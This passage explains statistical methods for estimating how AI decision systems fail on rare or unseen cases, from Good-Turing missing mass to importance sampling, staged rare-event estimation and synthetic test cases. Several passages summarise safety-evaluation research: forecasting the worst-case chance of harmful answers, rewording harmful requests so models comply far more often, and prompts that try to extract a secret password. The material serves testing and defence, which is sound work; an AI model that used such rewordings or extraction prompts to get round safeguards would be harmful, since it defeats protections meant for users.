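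Statisticians call profiles that appear once *singletons*. If the invented system's 10,000 test cases include 800 singletons, the estimated missing mass is 8%, so about 80,000 of next year's million cases would have a profile that is not in the test set. The tester can make this estimate without knowing how many profiles exist or what the missing ones are.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, worked out how far off the estimate tends to be. For the least favourable population, the average squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, the typical error is about 0.8 percentage points. Their more detailed formula, which uses the numbers of profiles seen once and twice, gives a typical error of about 0.4 points when 800 profiles are seen once and 300 twice. A guarantee that holds for every population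 has to be looser. A result of McAllester and Ortiz, as stated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), puts the true value within about five points of the estimate with 95% probability, so between roughly 3% and 13% here.

The estimate is much less reliable in very small samples. Rajaraman and colleagues illustrate their definitions with the sample b, c, b from an alphabet of a, b, c and d. Only c appears once, so the estimate is one third, but if all four letters are equally common, the missing mass is one half. A sample of one case always gives an estimate of 100%. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) proposes a correction for small samples and illustrates it with a language model that answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. Answers that haven't yet appeared there have a combined probability of 21%.

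Faulty records also distort the estimate. If clerks make a typing error on 1% of the 10,000 forms and each error creates a profile that nobody has, the errors add about 100 singletons and raise the estimate from 8% to about 9%. Duplicate records lower the estimate, because when the same person appears in the data twice, her profile no longer counts as a singleton, even if nobody else shares it.

### Finer descriptions

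The missing mass depends on how much detail the profiles contain. Adding a question to the form can split a group of people who shared a profile, but it can never merge two profiles. Anyone who was unique before is still unique, so the number of singletons can't fall, and neither can the true missing mass.

The next table shows how fast this happens for 10,000 people who fill in a form of yes-or-no questions, if each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and independent of the others.

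| Questions on the form | Possible profiles | Expected singletons | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | fewer than 1 | about 0% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 870 | 9% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 5,430 | 54% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 8,590 | 86% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,910 | 99% |

The estimate rises more slowly in practice because real answers are correlated, but with enough detail everyone is unique and it reaches 100%. This is the reference class problem again. An estimate of 8% means little unless the tester also reports which facts went into the profiles. The tester can sensibly leave out details that should not affect the decision, such as the day a claim arrived, but may be wrong about which details the system is sensitive to.

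### Blind-spot mass

A single example of a profile is not much of a test of how a system handles that profile. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the missing mass to include profiles with too few examples. It defines *blind-spot mass* as the total probability of all profiles that appear fewer than τ times in the sample, where the user chooses τ. When τ = 1, this equals the missing mass.

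Good and Turing's argument also applies here. The next case's profile has appeared fewer than τ times before exactly when it appears at most τ times once that case is counted. A tester can therefore estimate blind-spot mass as the share of sampled cases whose profile appears at most τ times. Suppose τ is 3 and the 10,000 test cases include 800 profiles seen once, 300 seen twice and 150 seen three times. Those profiles cover 800 + 600 + 450 = 1,850 cases, so about 18.5% of future cases will have a profile with fewer than three examples in the test set.

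Pal and colleagues relate this to accuracy using the weighted average from the previous section, with well-supported profiles as one group and the rest as the other. With a blind-spot mass of 18.5%, a system that is right on 98% of the well-supported cases and 80% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 94.7%. This is a ceiling on overall accuracy, as Pal and colleagues call it, only if the system's accuracy on the poorly supported profiles is known.

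Their main data come from wearable motion sensors used to recognise what the wearer is doing. From one public dataset, they used 1,533 five-second recordings of two people doing 14 activities. Adding the tilt of the sensor to the description raised the number of distinct states from 14 to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. Blind-spot mass rose with each addition. For a company's own dataset of 1,674 recordings, described in still finer detail, they report that about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They also got about 95% for 275 hospital admissions, grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code.

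Pal and colleagues see this match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of AI systems in use. The match may well be a coincidence, because the figure depends heavily on sample size and level of detail. With only 275 admissions and thousands of possible diagnoses, few codes could appear five times. A set of 275,000 admissions would have far more than five examples of every common diagnosis, so its blind-spot mass at the same threshold would be much lower.

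Although Pal and colleagues present the method as a Good-Turing framework, they estimate each state's probability by its share of the sample, which gives states that never appeared a probability of zero. Their estimate would therefore be zero for any dataset at τ = 1, though at τ = 5 it differs little from the Good-Turing estimate. Their figure for the hospital data corresponds to 261 of the 275 admissions, and the Good-Turing version could add only a few more. In the public dataset, each recording also overlaps the next by half, so the recordings are not independent draws.

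The risk-weighted version is more useful for decision systems. It multiplies each state's probability by a weight for how serious an error would be. In the paper's example, falls have a weight of 1 and walking has a weight of 0.2. A benefits agency could similarly give more weight to claims where a wrong refusal would leave someone homeless.

### How common a missing circumstance can be

A missing mass of 8% might consist of 800 circumstances that each affect 1 in 10,000 people, or of 80,000 that each affect one in a million. In the first situation, developers could reduce the missing mass by collecting more cases. In the second, most of the missing circumstances would still be missing after they doubled the test set.

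A tester can put an upper limit on how common any circumstance missing from the test set is. By the rule of three, a circumstance chosen in advance and absent from 10,000 cases probably affects no more than 300 people in a million. The rule fails if the tester picks the circumstance because it was absent. Suppose a population consists of 3,333 circumstances, each affecting 300 people in a million. A sample of 10,000 has a 5% chance of missing each one, so it will miss about 166 of them.

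The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among all M possible categories, which gives a limit of ln(M/0.05)/n. With 10,000 cases, this is about 0.10% for 1,000 categories and 0.17% for a million. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that if M counts only the categories missing from the test set, the limit fails more often than it should.

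*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives a limit on how common a category missing from the test set can be. The limit doesn't depend on the number of categories, so it works even when nobody can list them. The proof raises each missing category's probability to a high power before adding them up, so that the largest one dominates the sum, and then finds the population for which this sum is largest on average. For 10,000 cases the limit is about 0.1%, so the developers can be fairly confident that their test set isn't missing any circumstance that affects more than about 1 in 1,000 people. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 1.45 million independent cases, more than the invented system handles in a year.

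Painsky's example comes from New Zealand, where a health ministry report for 2006 listed 58 new cancers among Māori women under 30. Only 37 of the report's 75 types of cancer occurred in this group. By Painsky's formula, a type that didn't occur could still account for up to about 9% of such cancers. The limit based on all 75 types is nearly 13%.

Painsky's limit assumes that every case belongs to exactly one category, but a patient can have several illnesses at once. Colombi and colleagues allow for this by treating each feature as present or absent in each person independently of the other features. They prove that no useful limit can then depend on the sample size and confidence level alone. Without a cap on the number of features, a population could have so many common ones that even a large sample would miss some by chance. They therefore estimate the average number of features per person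 from the data, which restricts how many common features there can be. For 10,000 people with an average of five features each, their formula gives a limit of about 0.11%.

They tried the method on genetic mutations in tumours, where the independence assumption is known to be false. In the four cancer types they plotted, new mutations kept appearing at an almost constant rate as they added patients, so many were still unseen. Yet each unseen mutation probably affected fewer than 5% of patients, and in breast cancer close to 1% or fewer.

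Testers can also use the limit to decide when to stop collecting cases. They choose the frequency above which a missing circumstance would matter, and add cases until the limit falls below it. Colombi and colleagues ran simulations comparing this method with a rule from ecology, which stops collection when the estimated missing mass drops below 1%. In populations with few rare species, the ecological rule usually stopped while at least one species above the chosen frequency was still missing. The ecological rule also never stops if 1% or more of the records are errors that look like new species, because the estimated missing mass then never falls below 1%.

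### Behaviour on unseen profiles

A tester can calculate the missing mass, the blind-spot mass and the limits on unseen categories without running the system. Two systems tested on the same 10,000 cases have the same missing mass of 8%, even if one handles every new profile correctly and the other gets them all wrong.

Scores on the singletons can partly distinguish such systems. By the same symmetry as before, the share of test cases that are singletons and that the system gets wrong estimates the share of future cases that will be new and that it will get wrong. If the invented system is wrong about 80 of the 800 singletons, its estimated error rate on unseen profiles is 10%. This estimate is valid only if the developers did not use the test cases to build or adjust the system. It is also an average over about 80,000 people a year, so the system could still be wrong about everyone in some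 group among them.

In one special case, the number of singletons does predict errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) study arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. The sample here is the model's training data. They consider a calibrated model, meaning one that produces statements of a given probability about as often as such statements occur in real text. They prove that, under some further conditions, such a model must make up these facts at a rate close to the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If half of the lunches appear once, about half of the lunches the model describes will be invented.

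The proof concerns models that have only learned to predict text and are writing without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala note that later training can reduce invented facts but make the model less well calibrated. They also find no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that follow from a rule, such as the answers to sums. Many benefits decisions are more like sums than like facts about what someone ate for lunch, because written rules determine the answer even for a combination of circumstances that no earlier claimant had.

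## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to observe

A test that only counts failures scores a near miss the same as a safe answer. By the rule of three, 10,000 cases without a failure are still consistent with a rate of up to 300 failures per million, even if the system passed every case comfortably. To estimate the rate of rarer failures without testing millions of cases, evaluators have to learn more from each case or choose cases better.

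### Extrapolating from near misses

A query that produced a good answer may still have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a bad one. Jones and colleagues measure this chance, the elicitation probability, for a small set of queries. They then forecast the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

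ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so any forecast on this scale converts back to a valid probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for high scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for many populations

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

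ψ = −(log n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in n therefore raises the forecast score by the same amount, which multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that one in 100 of the invented system's queries has at least a 10^−4 chance of a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−3 chance. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, so the factor is three quarters. If the line continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have about a 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, chance of a bad answer. The chance will be about 2% for the worst of 100,000 and about 5% for the worst of a million, which is a year's worth of queries.

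Jones and colleagues tried this on queries that sought dangerous information from two Claude models released in 2024 and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. With that margin, a forecast of 5% could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed piece of text, which can be computed directly from the model. Estimating the chance of any harmful answer took 100 or more samples per query.

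Later results are less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the chance that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, and about 60 times too low in one example chosen to show a large error. They also found that random noise tends to push a forecast based on ten scores upwards, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw few underestimates. But a tail that curves away from the line, or a rare kind of query missing from the test set, can push the forecast down.

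### Importance sampling

Extrapolation requires an elicitation probability for every query in the test, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. If a query gets a bad answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about a million answers to estimate that rate with a typical relative error of 10%. *Safe Start* (2026) gives the general rule that, for a fixed relative error, the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability being estimated, but well-chosen sampling methods can reduce this to growth with the logarithm of 1/p.

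One such method is *importance sampling*, which draws rare events more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Let P(y) be the probability that the system gives answer y to some query, and let h(y) be 1 if the answer is bad and 0 if it is not. The tester also needs an altered version of the system that gives bad answers more often. Let R(y) be its probability of giving answer y. Then

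failure rate = sum of P(y) × h(y)

= sum of R(y) × [P(y) / R(y)] × h(y)

The second line averages over answers from the altered version, with each bad answer counted as P(y)/R(y) of a failure. The two lines are equal as long as the altered version can produce every bad answer that the original can.

Suppose the invented system can make two kinds of mistakes when it answers a question about an appeal. It can cite a rule that doesn't exist or give the wrong deadline.

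| Bad answer | Chance in the original | Chance in the altered version | Weight | Expected number in 500 answers | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rule | 0.00006 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Wrong deadline | 0.00004 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.02 |

The weighted failures add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000. The typical error of this estimate is about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about two million answers to match that accuracy. A sample of 500 answers from the original system would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

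In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the altered version of the model by *steering*, or changing its internal activity as it writes. For hallucination, they take the average difference in activity between answers that contain made-up information and answers that don't, and add it to the model's activity. They also blend the steered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few words, because the weights become erratic when the two models differ too much. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, though, the brute-force benchmark was only a rough check, because its 10,000 samples would contain just one bad answer on average.

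One study compared importance sampling with ordinary sampling for estimating rates of hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in two small models, with 20 leading questions for each. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal from an internet hoax. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes replied that it could find no reliable information, and sometimes gave a scientific name and a habitat. In a sycophancy question, the user called nine-to-five work outdated and asked whether the model agreed. Some replies gave arguments on both sides, and others agreed with the user. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviors.

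Angell and colleagues chose leading questions because ordinary ones produce these faults too rarely for a brute-force check. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and it relies on a second model to judge the answers. If that judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will look like 11 in 10,000.

A poor choice of altered version can do more damage than a poor judge, because the results can look normal. Suppose the altered version in the example invents rules 20% of the time but gives the wrong deadline only once in 100,000 answers. Nearly every run of 500 answers will contain no wrong deadlines, and the estimated failure rate will be about 6 in 100,000, which is 40% too low. About one run in 200 will include a wrong deadline, and its huge weight will push the estimate to about 0.8%, 80 times the true rate. The average over many runs is still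 correct, but a tester usually has only one. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) describes this pattern of mostly low estimates and a few very high ones as a well-known property of unbiased estimates of rare events. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example with two separate regions of failure, in which 1,000 samples aimed at the more likely one almost always give an estimate about 46% too low.

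At still lower rates, the estimate can fall to zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied very small models and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered them. Their own method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates mattered about equally, but another method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates mattered much more. An agency deciding whether a system might wrongly cut off people's income would probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

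### The effect of rewording

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could measure how much the risk depends on a query's wording. They had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the system. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

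The worst of 25 estimates tends to be too high, for the same reason that the lowest of many subgroup scores tends to be too low. But direct sampling confirmed that the effect was real. With 100 answers per query, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and 31% of the worst rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 11% to 61%.

This matters for anyone who wants to know the risk for a particular situation, because people in the same situation will describe it differently. If the other 24 rewordings of that request to Phi-4 never produced a harmful answer, the average over all 25 would still be about 0.8%, roughly 8,000 times the figure for the original. A tester who measures one wording very precisely may therefore learn little about the situation itself. (Comparing answers across rewordings can also serve as a test in its own right, even when nobody knows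 the correct answer.)

### Splitting a failure into stages

A tester can also estimate the rate of a rare failure by breaking the path to it into more common steps. If one case in ten reaches some warning level, one in ten of those reaches a higher level, and one in ten of those fails, the failure rate is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. The tester can estimate each fraction from a modest number of cases.

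*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often models write extremely long answers. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers, which sets a length cut-off. It then makes small changes to those prompts, accepting only changes that keep the answer above the cut-off, until there are 1,000 cases again, and repeats the selection. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs rose from 878 tokens (fragments of text) to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the last group reached the target of 20,000. The estimated rate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, and ordinary sampling would have found about one such answer in the same number.

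In four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average estimate fell within the expected range. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for rates like those they checked. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea within a single answer. As the model writes, they shift their sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. This requires only signals from the model's internal activity, not an altered version of the model.

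Staging works when a serious failure has milder versions that lead up to it, as a very long answer does. It works less well for a system that handles every ordinary claim correctly but always refuses people with one unusual circumstance, because the ordinary claims contain no evidence of the failure.

The stages can also be steps in a process. Suppose someone wrongly loses their benefits only if the system recommends it and a caseworker approves it. If the system makes no such recommendation in 300 tests, and caseworkers reject all 300 wrongful recommendations planted among their files, each mistake probably has a rate below 1%. Both together should then happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. Showing this by testing the whole process would take about 30,000 cases without a failure.

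Multiplying the two rates gives too low an estimate if both mistakes have the same cause. When the form has no field for the fact that decides a claim, the system and the caseworker reading that form are both likely to miss it. At worst, the caseworker approves every mistake the system makes, and the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Unusual claims seem especially likely to cause these shared mistakes, and planted mistakes may not resemble the ones that occur on such claims.

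*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such assumptions matter for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It considers a dangerous four-step task where an agent has failed all ten tests of each step, and calculates how many attempts at single steps the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the answer is 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the answer is only ten. These figures assume that an agent placed at a step by the testers is at least as likely to succeed there as one that arrived on its own. The tests do not check this, and the paper cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues that step-by-step estimates can understate how often agents finish the whole task.

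### Proving part of the input space safe

When software follows written rules, testers can sometimes prove that it gives the right result for a whole range of inputs, then test samples only from the rest. If the unproven inputs make up a share w of cases, and the software fails on a share r of those, its overall failure rate is w × r.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) illustrates this with a small safety monitor that takes one number as input. Small numbers are much more common than large ones, and the program can fail only when the number is 50 or more. A solver, which is software that checks logical statements over whole ranges of values, proves that every input below 50 is safe. This covers 99.43% of cases without any tests. The condition that determines whether the program fails on the remaining inputs is too hard for the solver, so the method samples only from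 those inputs. Only about one in 175 ordinary tests would have used an input of 50 or more.

A proof that covers most cases can greatly reduce the testing needed. To show by sampling alone that a failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion clean runs. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of cases, three million clean runs from the rest are enough, and if it covers all but a millionth, 3,000 are enough. For the invented system, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would normally take 300,000 clean cases. With a proof that covers the simplest 99% of claims, it would take 3,000 clean cases from the other 1%.

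Those figures are calculations, and the experimental results were more mixed. On 126 benchmark programs, the combined method did better than plain sampling on 64 and worse on 62, though it found the exact rate for 59 of them. The current tool handles programs that use whole-number arithmetic and always give the same output for the same input, so it would suit benefit rules written as code much better than it would suit a language model. Ray and Thakkar's guarantee also assumes that the tester knows exactly how common each input is.

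### People outside the sampled population

Each rate in this section depends on both the system and the population of cases. Eshra and colleagues used a small language model to help generate their prompts, and changing that model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, the rate at which Qwen3.8-27B fell into endless repetition was about 5% with one set of prompts and 0.09% with another. They warn that their figures do not estimate how often these failures happen in real use.

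Sampling real use helps, but even a very large sample can leave people out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes forecasts of how often OpenAI's new models would misbehave, based on about 1.3 million past conversations. Most of the study excluded conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, and the paper states that its estimates best represent the traffic left after filtering. Someone who attached a hospital letter and asked what it meant for her benefits would be missing from that part of the study.

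A forecast can be too low when the test set is missing the riskiest cases. Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and collected prompts that tried to extract it. The most effective kind made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually had none, while a set of 891 usually had at least one. Forecasts from the small set were typically too low. They argue that no better forecasting formula can fix this if scores on common prompts are little help in predicting scores on rare ones. The same could happen to the invented system. The line fitted earlier puts the worst of 100,000 queries at a 2% chance of a bad answer, but if one person in 100,000 has a circumstance that the system always gets wrong, that person's true chance is 100%.

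Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst scores follow the line. This cut the squared error of the password forecasts by a factor of about 60, but the training prompts had to include some of the rare kind. Angell and colleagues also report good forecasts for unseen queries, in a test that randomly split 7,725 rewordings of the 309 requests into two sets. Their description suggests that they split the individual rewordings. If so, nearly every request had versions in both sets, and the unseen queries were new wordings of familiar requests.

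A proof can cover people who appear in no sample, because it holds for every input in its range, including combinations that no claimant has had. But it covers only the facts that the form records. Importance sampling can also help with a person missing from the data, if someone thinks of her situation, writes it as a query and can recognise a wrong answer. It then estimates how often the system would fail her, but not how many other people are in her position.

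## Generating artificial cases

If no sample contains a person's circumstances, a tester has to make up a case to find out how the system would treat that person. A *synthetic case* is one made using rules, a knowledge base, a simulator or a language model. It is useful only if it could really happen and the tester knows the right answer. Methods that are good at meeting one of these conditions are often weak at meeting the other.

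### Simulating patients from a catalogue of diseases

Medical catalogues list the causes of many rare diseases and how often each symptom occurs, so the simplest simulators pick a disease and then choose the patient's symptoms at random according to those frequencies. In an example from *Clinical phenotype-based gene prioritization*, a disease has two symptoms, with frequencies of 25% and 50%. For each simulated patient, the program draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. It adds the first symptom if its number is 0.25 or less, and the second if its number is 0.5 or less. The reference answer is the disease the program started from, so nobody has to diagnose the patient.

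This treats the symptoms as independent. In the example, 12.5% of simulated patients have both symptoms and 37.5% have neither. If the first symptom always brings on the second, the true figures are 25% and 50%. Records made this way are also cleaner than real ones. *A new method to measure the semantic similarity from query phenotypic abnormalities* therefore made versions of its 1,100 simulated patients with unrelated symptoms added or precise symptoms replaced by vaguer ones.

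*Computational evaluation of exome sequence data using human and model organism phenotypes* (Bone, Washington and colleagues, 2015) used 10,000 simulated patients to test Exomiser, a program that ranks a patient's genetic variants by how likely they are to have caused the disease. Each simulated patient had one of 1,092 real exomes (the parts of the genome that code for proteins) from the public 1000 Genomes Project, with a known disease-causing mutation inserted, and the symptoms that a standard catalogue lists for that disease. Exomiser ranked the inserted mutation first in 96% to 97% of cases, and in 90% to 96% when the symptom lists were short, partly vague and mixed with irrelevant symptoms.

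To imitate an undiscovered disease, they deleted the link between the gene and the disease from Exomiser's database, so that it had to rely on similar diseases, animal studies and related proteins. Exomiser still ranked the mutation first in 74% to 87% of cases, but this result was inflated. Exomiser discards variants that are common in the population, and some of its frequency data came from the same project as the exomes, which made the harmless variants unrealistically easy to discard. Without that data, it ranked the mutation first in 52% to 64% of cases.

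*Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions* (Alsentzer, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) describes simulated patients meant to be hard to diagnose. There are 20 patients for each of 2,134 diseases in Orphanet, a rare disease database, for a total of 42,680. Each patient has a list of symptoms, some present and some absent, and about 14 candidate genes, one of which is the cause. Many of the wrong genes were chosen to look plausible. About a third, for instance, cause diseases that share symptoms with the patient's own.

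The table follows one patient with Wolfram syndrome, which typically causes diabetes and wasting of the optic nerve. The probabilities of removing or blurring a symptom come from Alsentzer and colleagues, but the symptom frequencies and the outcomes of the random draws are invented.

| Step | What the simulator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Looks up Wolfram syndrome | Cause: the gene WFS1. Diabetes 95%, optic atrophy 90%, hearing loss 65%, bladder problems 60% |
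| Draw symptoms | Compares a random number with each frequency | Present: diabetes, optic atrophy, hearing loss. Absent: bladder problems |
| Remove | Drops each present symptom with probability 0.7 and each absent one with probability 0.2 | Present: optic atrophy. Absent: bladder problems |
| Blur | Replaces each remaining symptom with a more general one with probability 0.15 | Optic atrophy becomes "abnormal optic nerve" |
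| Add noise | Adds complaints that are common at the patient's age, using insurance claims | Present: also asthma |
| Add a tempting wrong gene | Picks Alström syndrome, which shares five symptoms with Wolfram syndrome | Adds the gene ALMS1 and a symptom that both diseases can cause. Lists as absent an eye disease that most Alström patients have |
| Finish | Adds the other wrong genes | A teenager with three present symptoms, two absent ones and 14 candidate genes. Reference answer: WFS1 |

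The program under test receives everything except the reference answer and ranks the 14 genes. The reference answer is certain because the simulator started from it, but even a perfect doctor might not be able to work it out from the rest of the record. This record no longer includes diabetes, which is half of the usual clue. Such a gap is less likely to make a case unsolvable in the actual dataset, where patients have about 18 present symptoms on average.

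Alsentzer and colleagues also measured how much each part of their simulation method adds to the difficulty. With unaltered symptoms and randomly chosen wrong genes, one ranking program placed the right gene at position 1.86 on average. Altering the symptoms moved that average only to 1.96, adding plausible but wrong genes moved it to 2.57, and doing both moved it to 2.94. A simulator that alters only the symptoms will therefore probably make diagnosis look too easy.

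### Selecting improbable examples

Testers can also look for the oddest examples in data they already have. In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate the probability of each example's wording. They put the least probable examples in the test set and trained other models on the rest.

Training on probable examples and testing on improbable ones produced higher error rates than a random split. The error rate rose by 59% on turning questions into database queries (from 21.4% to 34.0%), by 93% on judging whether one sentence follows from another (from 9.0% to 17.4%), and by 33% on answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (from 15.6% to 20.7%). Reversing the split on the sentence task, by training on improbable examples and testing on probable ones, gave an error rate of only 3.3%. The difficulty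 therefore comes from the improbable examples themselves, and not just from a mismatch between training and testing.

Some of those examples are hard for people too, and human accuracy on the sentence task fell from 88.7% to 83.6%. Length also matters, because a long sentence is nearly always less probable than a short one. On the database task, accuracy fell by 12.6 points with the basic method and by 7.3 points when Godbole and Jia controlled for length.

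The method requires almost no resources, but it can only re-sort existing examples, and Godbole and Jia accept that a missing type of example may require new data. Improbable wording also doesn't necessarily indicate an unusual situation. A badly spelt question about a common benefit could easily score as less probable than a plainly worded one from someone with a unique combination of circumstances.

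### Cases written by language models

Language models can write new cases, but they tend to write typical ones. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) asked GPT-4 to fill in general rules using less frequent terms, but the resulting statements were about as probable as the ones it usually writes. The paper's own method, LINK, fills in a rule one variable at a time. One rule states that if a person is allergic to A, ingredient Z is a kind of A, and dish B contains Z, then the person can't eat B. For each variable, LINK asks a language model for many possible values, uses a second model to discard values that are false or of the wrong type, and uses a third to find the least probable of the rest.

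LINK produced 54,000 rare statements from 417 rules, along with 54,000 common ones for comparison. Paid reviewers judged about 84% of a sample to be correct, compared with 78% of statements GPT-4 wrote without LINK. One of the paper's examples of a rare statement is that a person with hepatitis should take sofosbuvir, which is right only for hepatitis C.

GPT-4 then had to judge whether such statements were true, and it got credit for a statement only if it answered correctly for all 13 wordings of the question. It succeeded on 23.6% of the common statements and 18.7% of the rare ones. People with a search engine scored 83% and 82%, so the rare statements were not simply confusing. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would probably do much better on both kinds.

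Newer generators often include facts that a program can check. *Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) generated cases for disaster triage using START, a simple procedure that sorts casualties into four groups by breathing, circulation and consciousness. For each case, a language model wrote a triage group, a set of vital signs and a description of the casualty. A program then checked that the group followed from the vital signs, that the signs were medically possible (someone who can walk must have a pulse at the wrist) and that the description matched them. This produced 500 cases for each group. An earlier set of 54 adult cases, compiled by hand from training materials, had only three in the group for people who are dead or beyond help.

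This approach should suit benefits decisions that follow written rules. It doesn't help when the right answer depends on judgement, because no program can check such an answer.

A generator can also leave out a fact that a decision needs. *PSEBench* (2026) includes 1,362 generated reports of patient safety incidents with missing information, and measures how often a model requests more. GPT-5.5 made no request in 16% of these cases, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B made none in 77%. Past records are poorly suited to this test because they usually include the facts that people found out later.

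### Covering combinations of features

When testers know the possible features, they can plan their cases to cover combinations systematically. The 20 yes-or-no questions on the invented system's form allow over a million sets of answers, too many for people to check. A more modest goal is that, for every pair of questions, each of the four combinations of answers appears on at least one form. There are 190 pairs, so the forms must cover 760 combinations, and each completed form covers 190 of them.

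Eight forms are enough to cover all four combinations of answers to any two yes-or-no questions. On the first form, every answer is no. On the other seven, each question is answered yes on exactly four, with a different set of four for each question. There are 35 ways to choose four forms out of seven, so this works for up to 35 questions. Any two questions share at least one form where both answers are yes, because two sets of four can't fit into seven forms without overlapping. Since the two sets differ, there is also a form where only the first answer is yes and another where only the second is. Both answers are no on the first form.

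Covering larger combinations takes more forms, but still far fewer than a million. The last column shows how many forms must be completed at random for the expected number of missing combinations to fall below one.

| Questions considered together | Combinations to cover | Random forms needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 760 | 24 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 69 |
| 4 | 77,520 | 175 |
| 5 | 496,128 | 414 |

A sample of past cases covers combinations much less evenly than the eight planned forms do. If two independent traits each affect 1% of people, 1 in 10,000 people has both, and a test set of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing nobody with both. The planned forms always include the pair. They may still miss a failure that requires four facts at once, such as being over 50, having epilepsy, working nights and caring for a disabled brother.

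The planned forms can also describe impossible people, such as a claimant who is both under 16 and drawing a retirement pension, so testers have to rule out some combinations. Someone still has to work out the right decision for each form. The seven mixed forms average about 11 yes answers out of 20, so a failure could have many causes. The tester has to change the answers one at a time to find the one responsible.

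The tester also has to choose the features. Chang, Shen and colleagues argue in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) that developers should map out the conditions a system must handle instead of waiting for errors. Their example is a self-driving system involved in a crash with a parked fire truck in 2023 and an incident with a parked school bus in 2025. They suspect the developers fixed only the fire truck problem and not the general condition, which was a public service vehicle stopped in traffic with people nearby.

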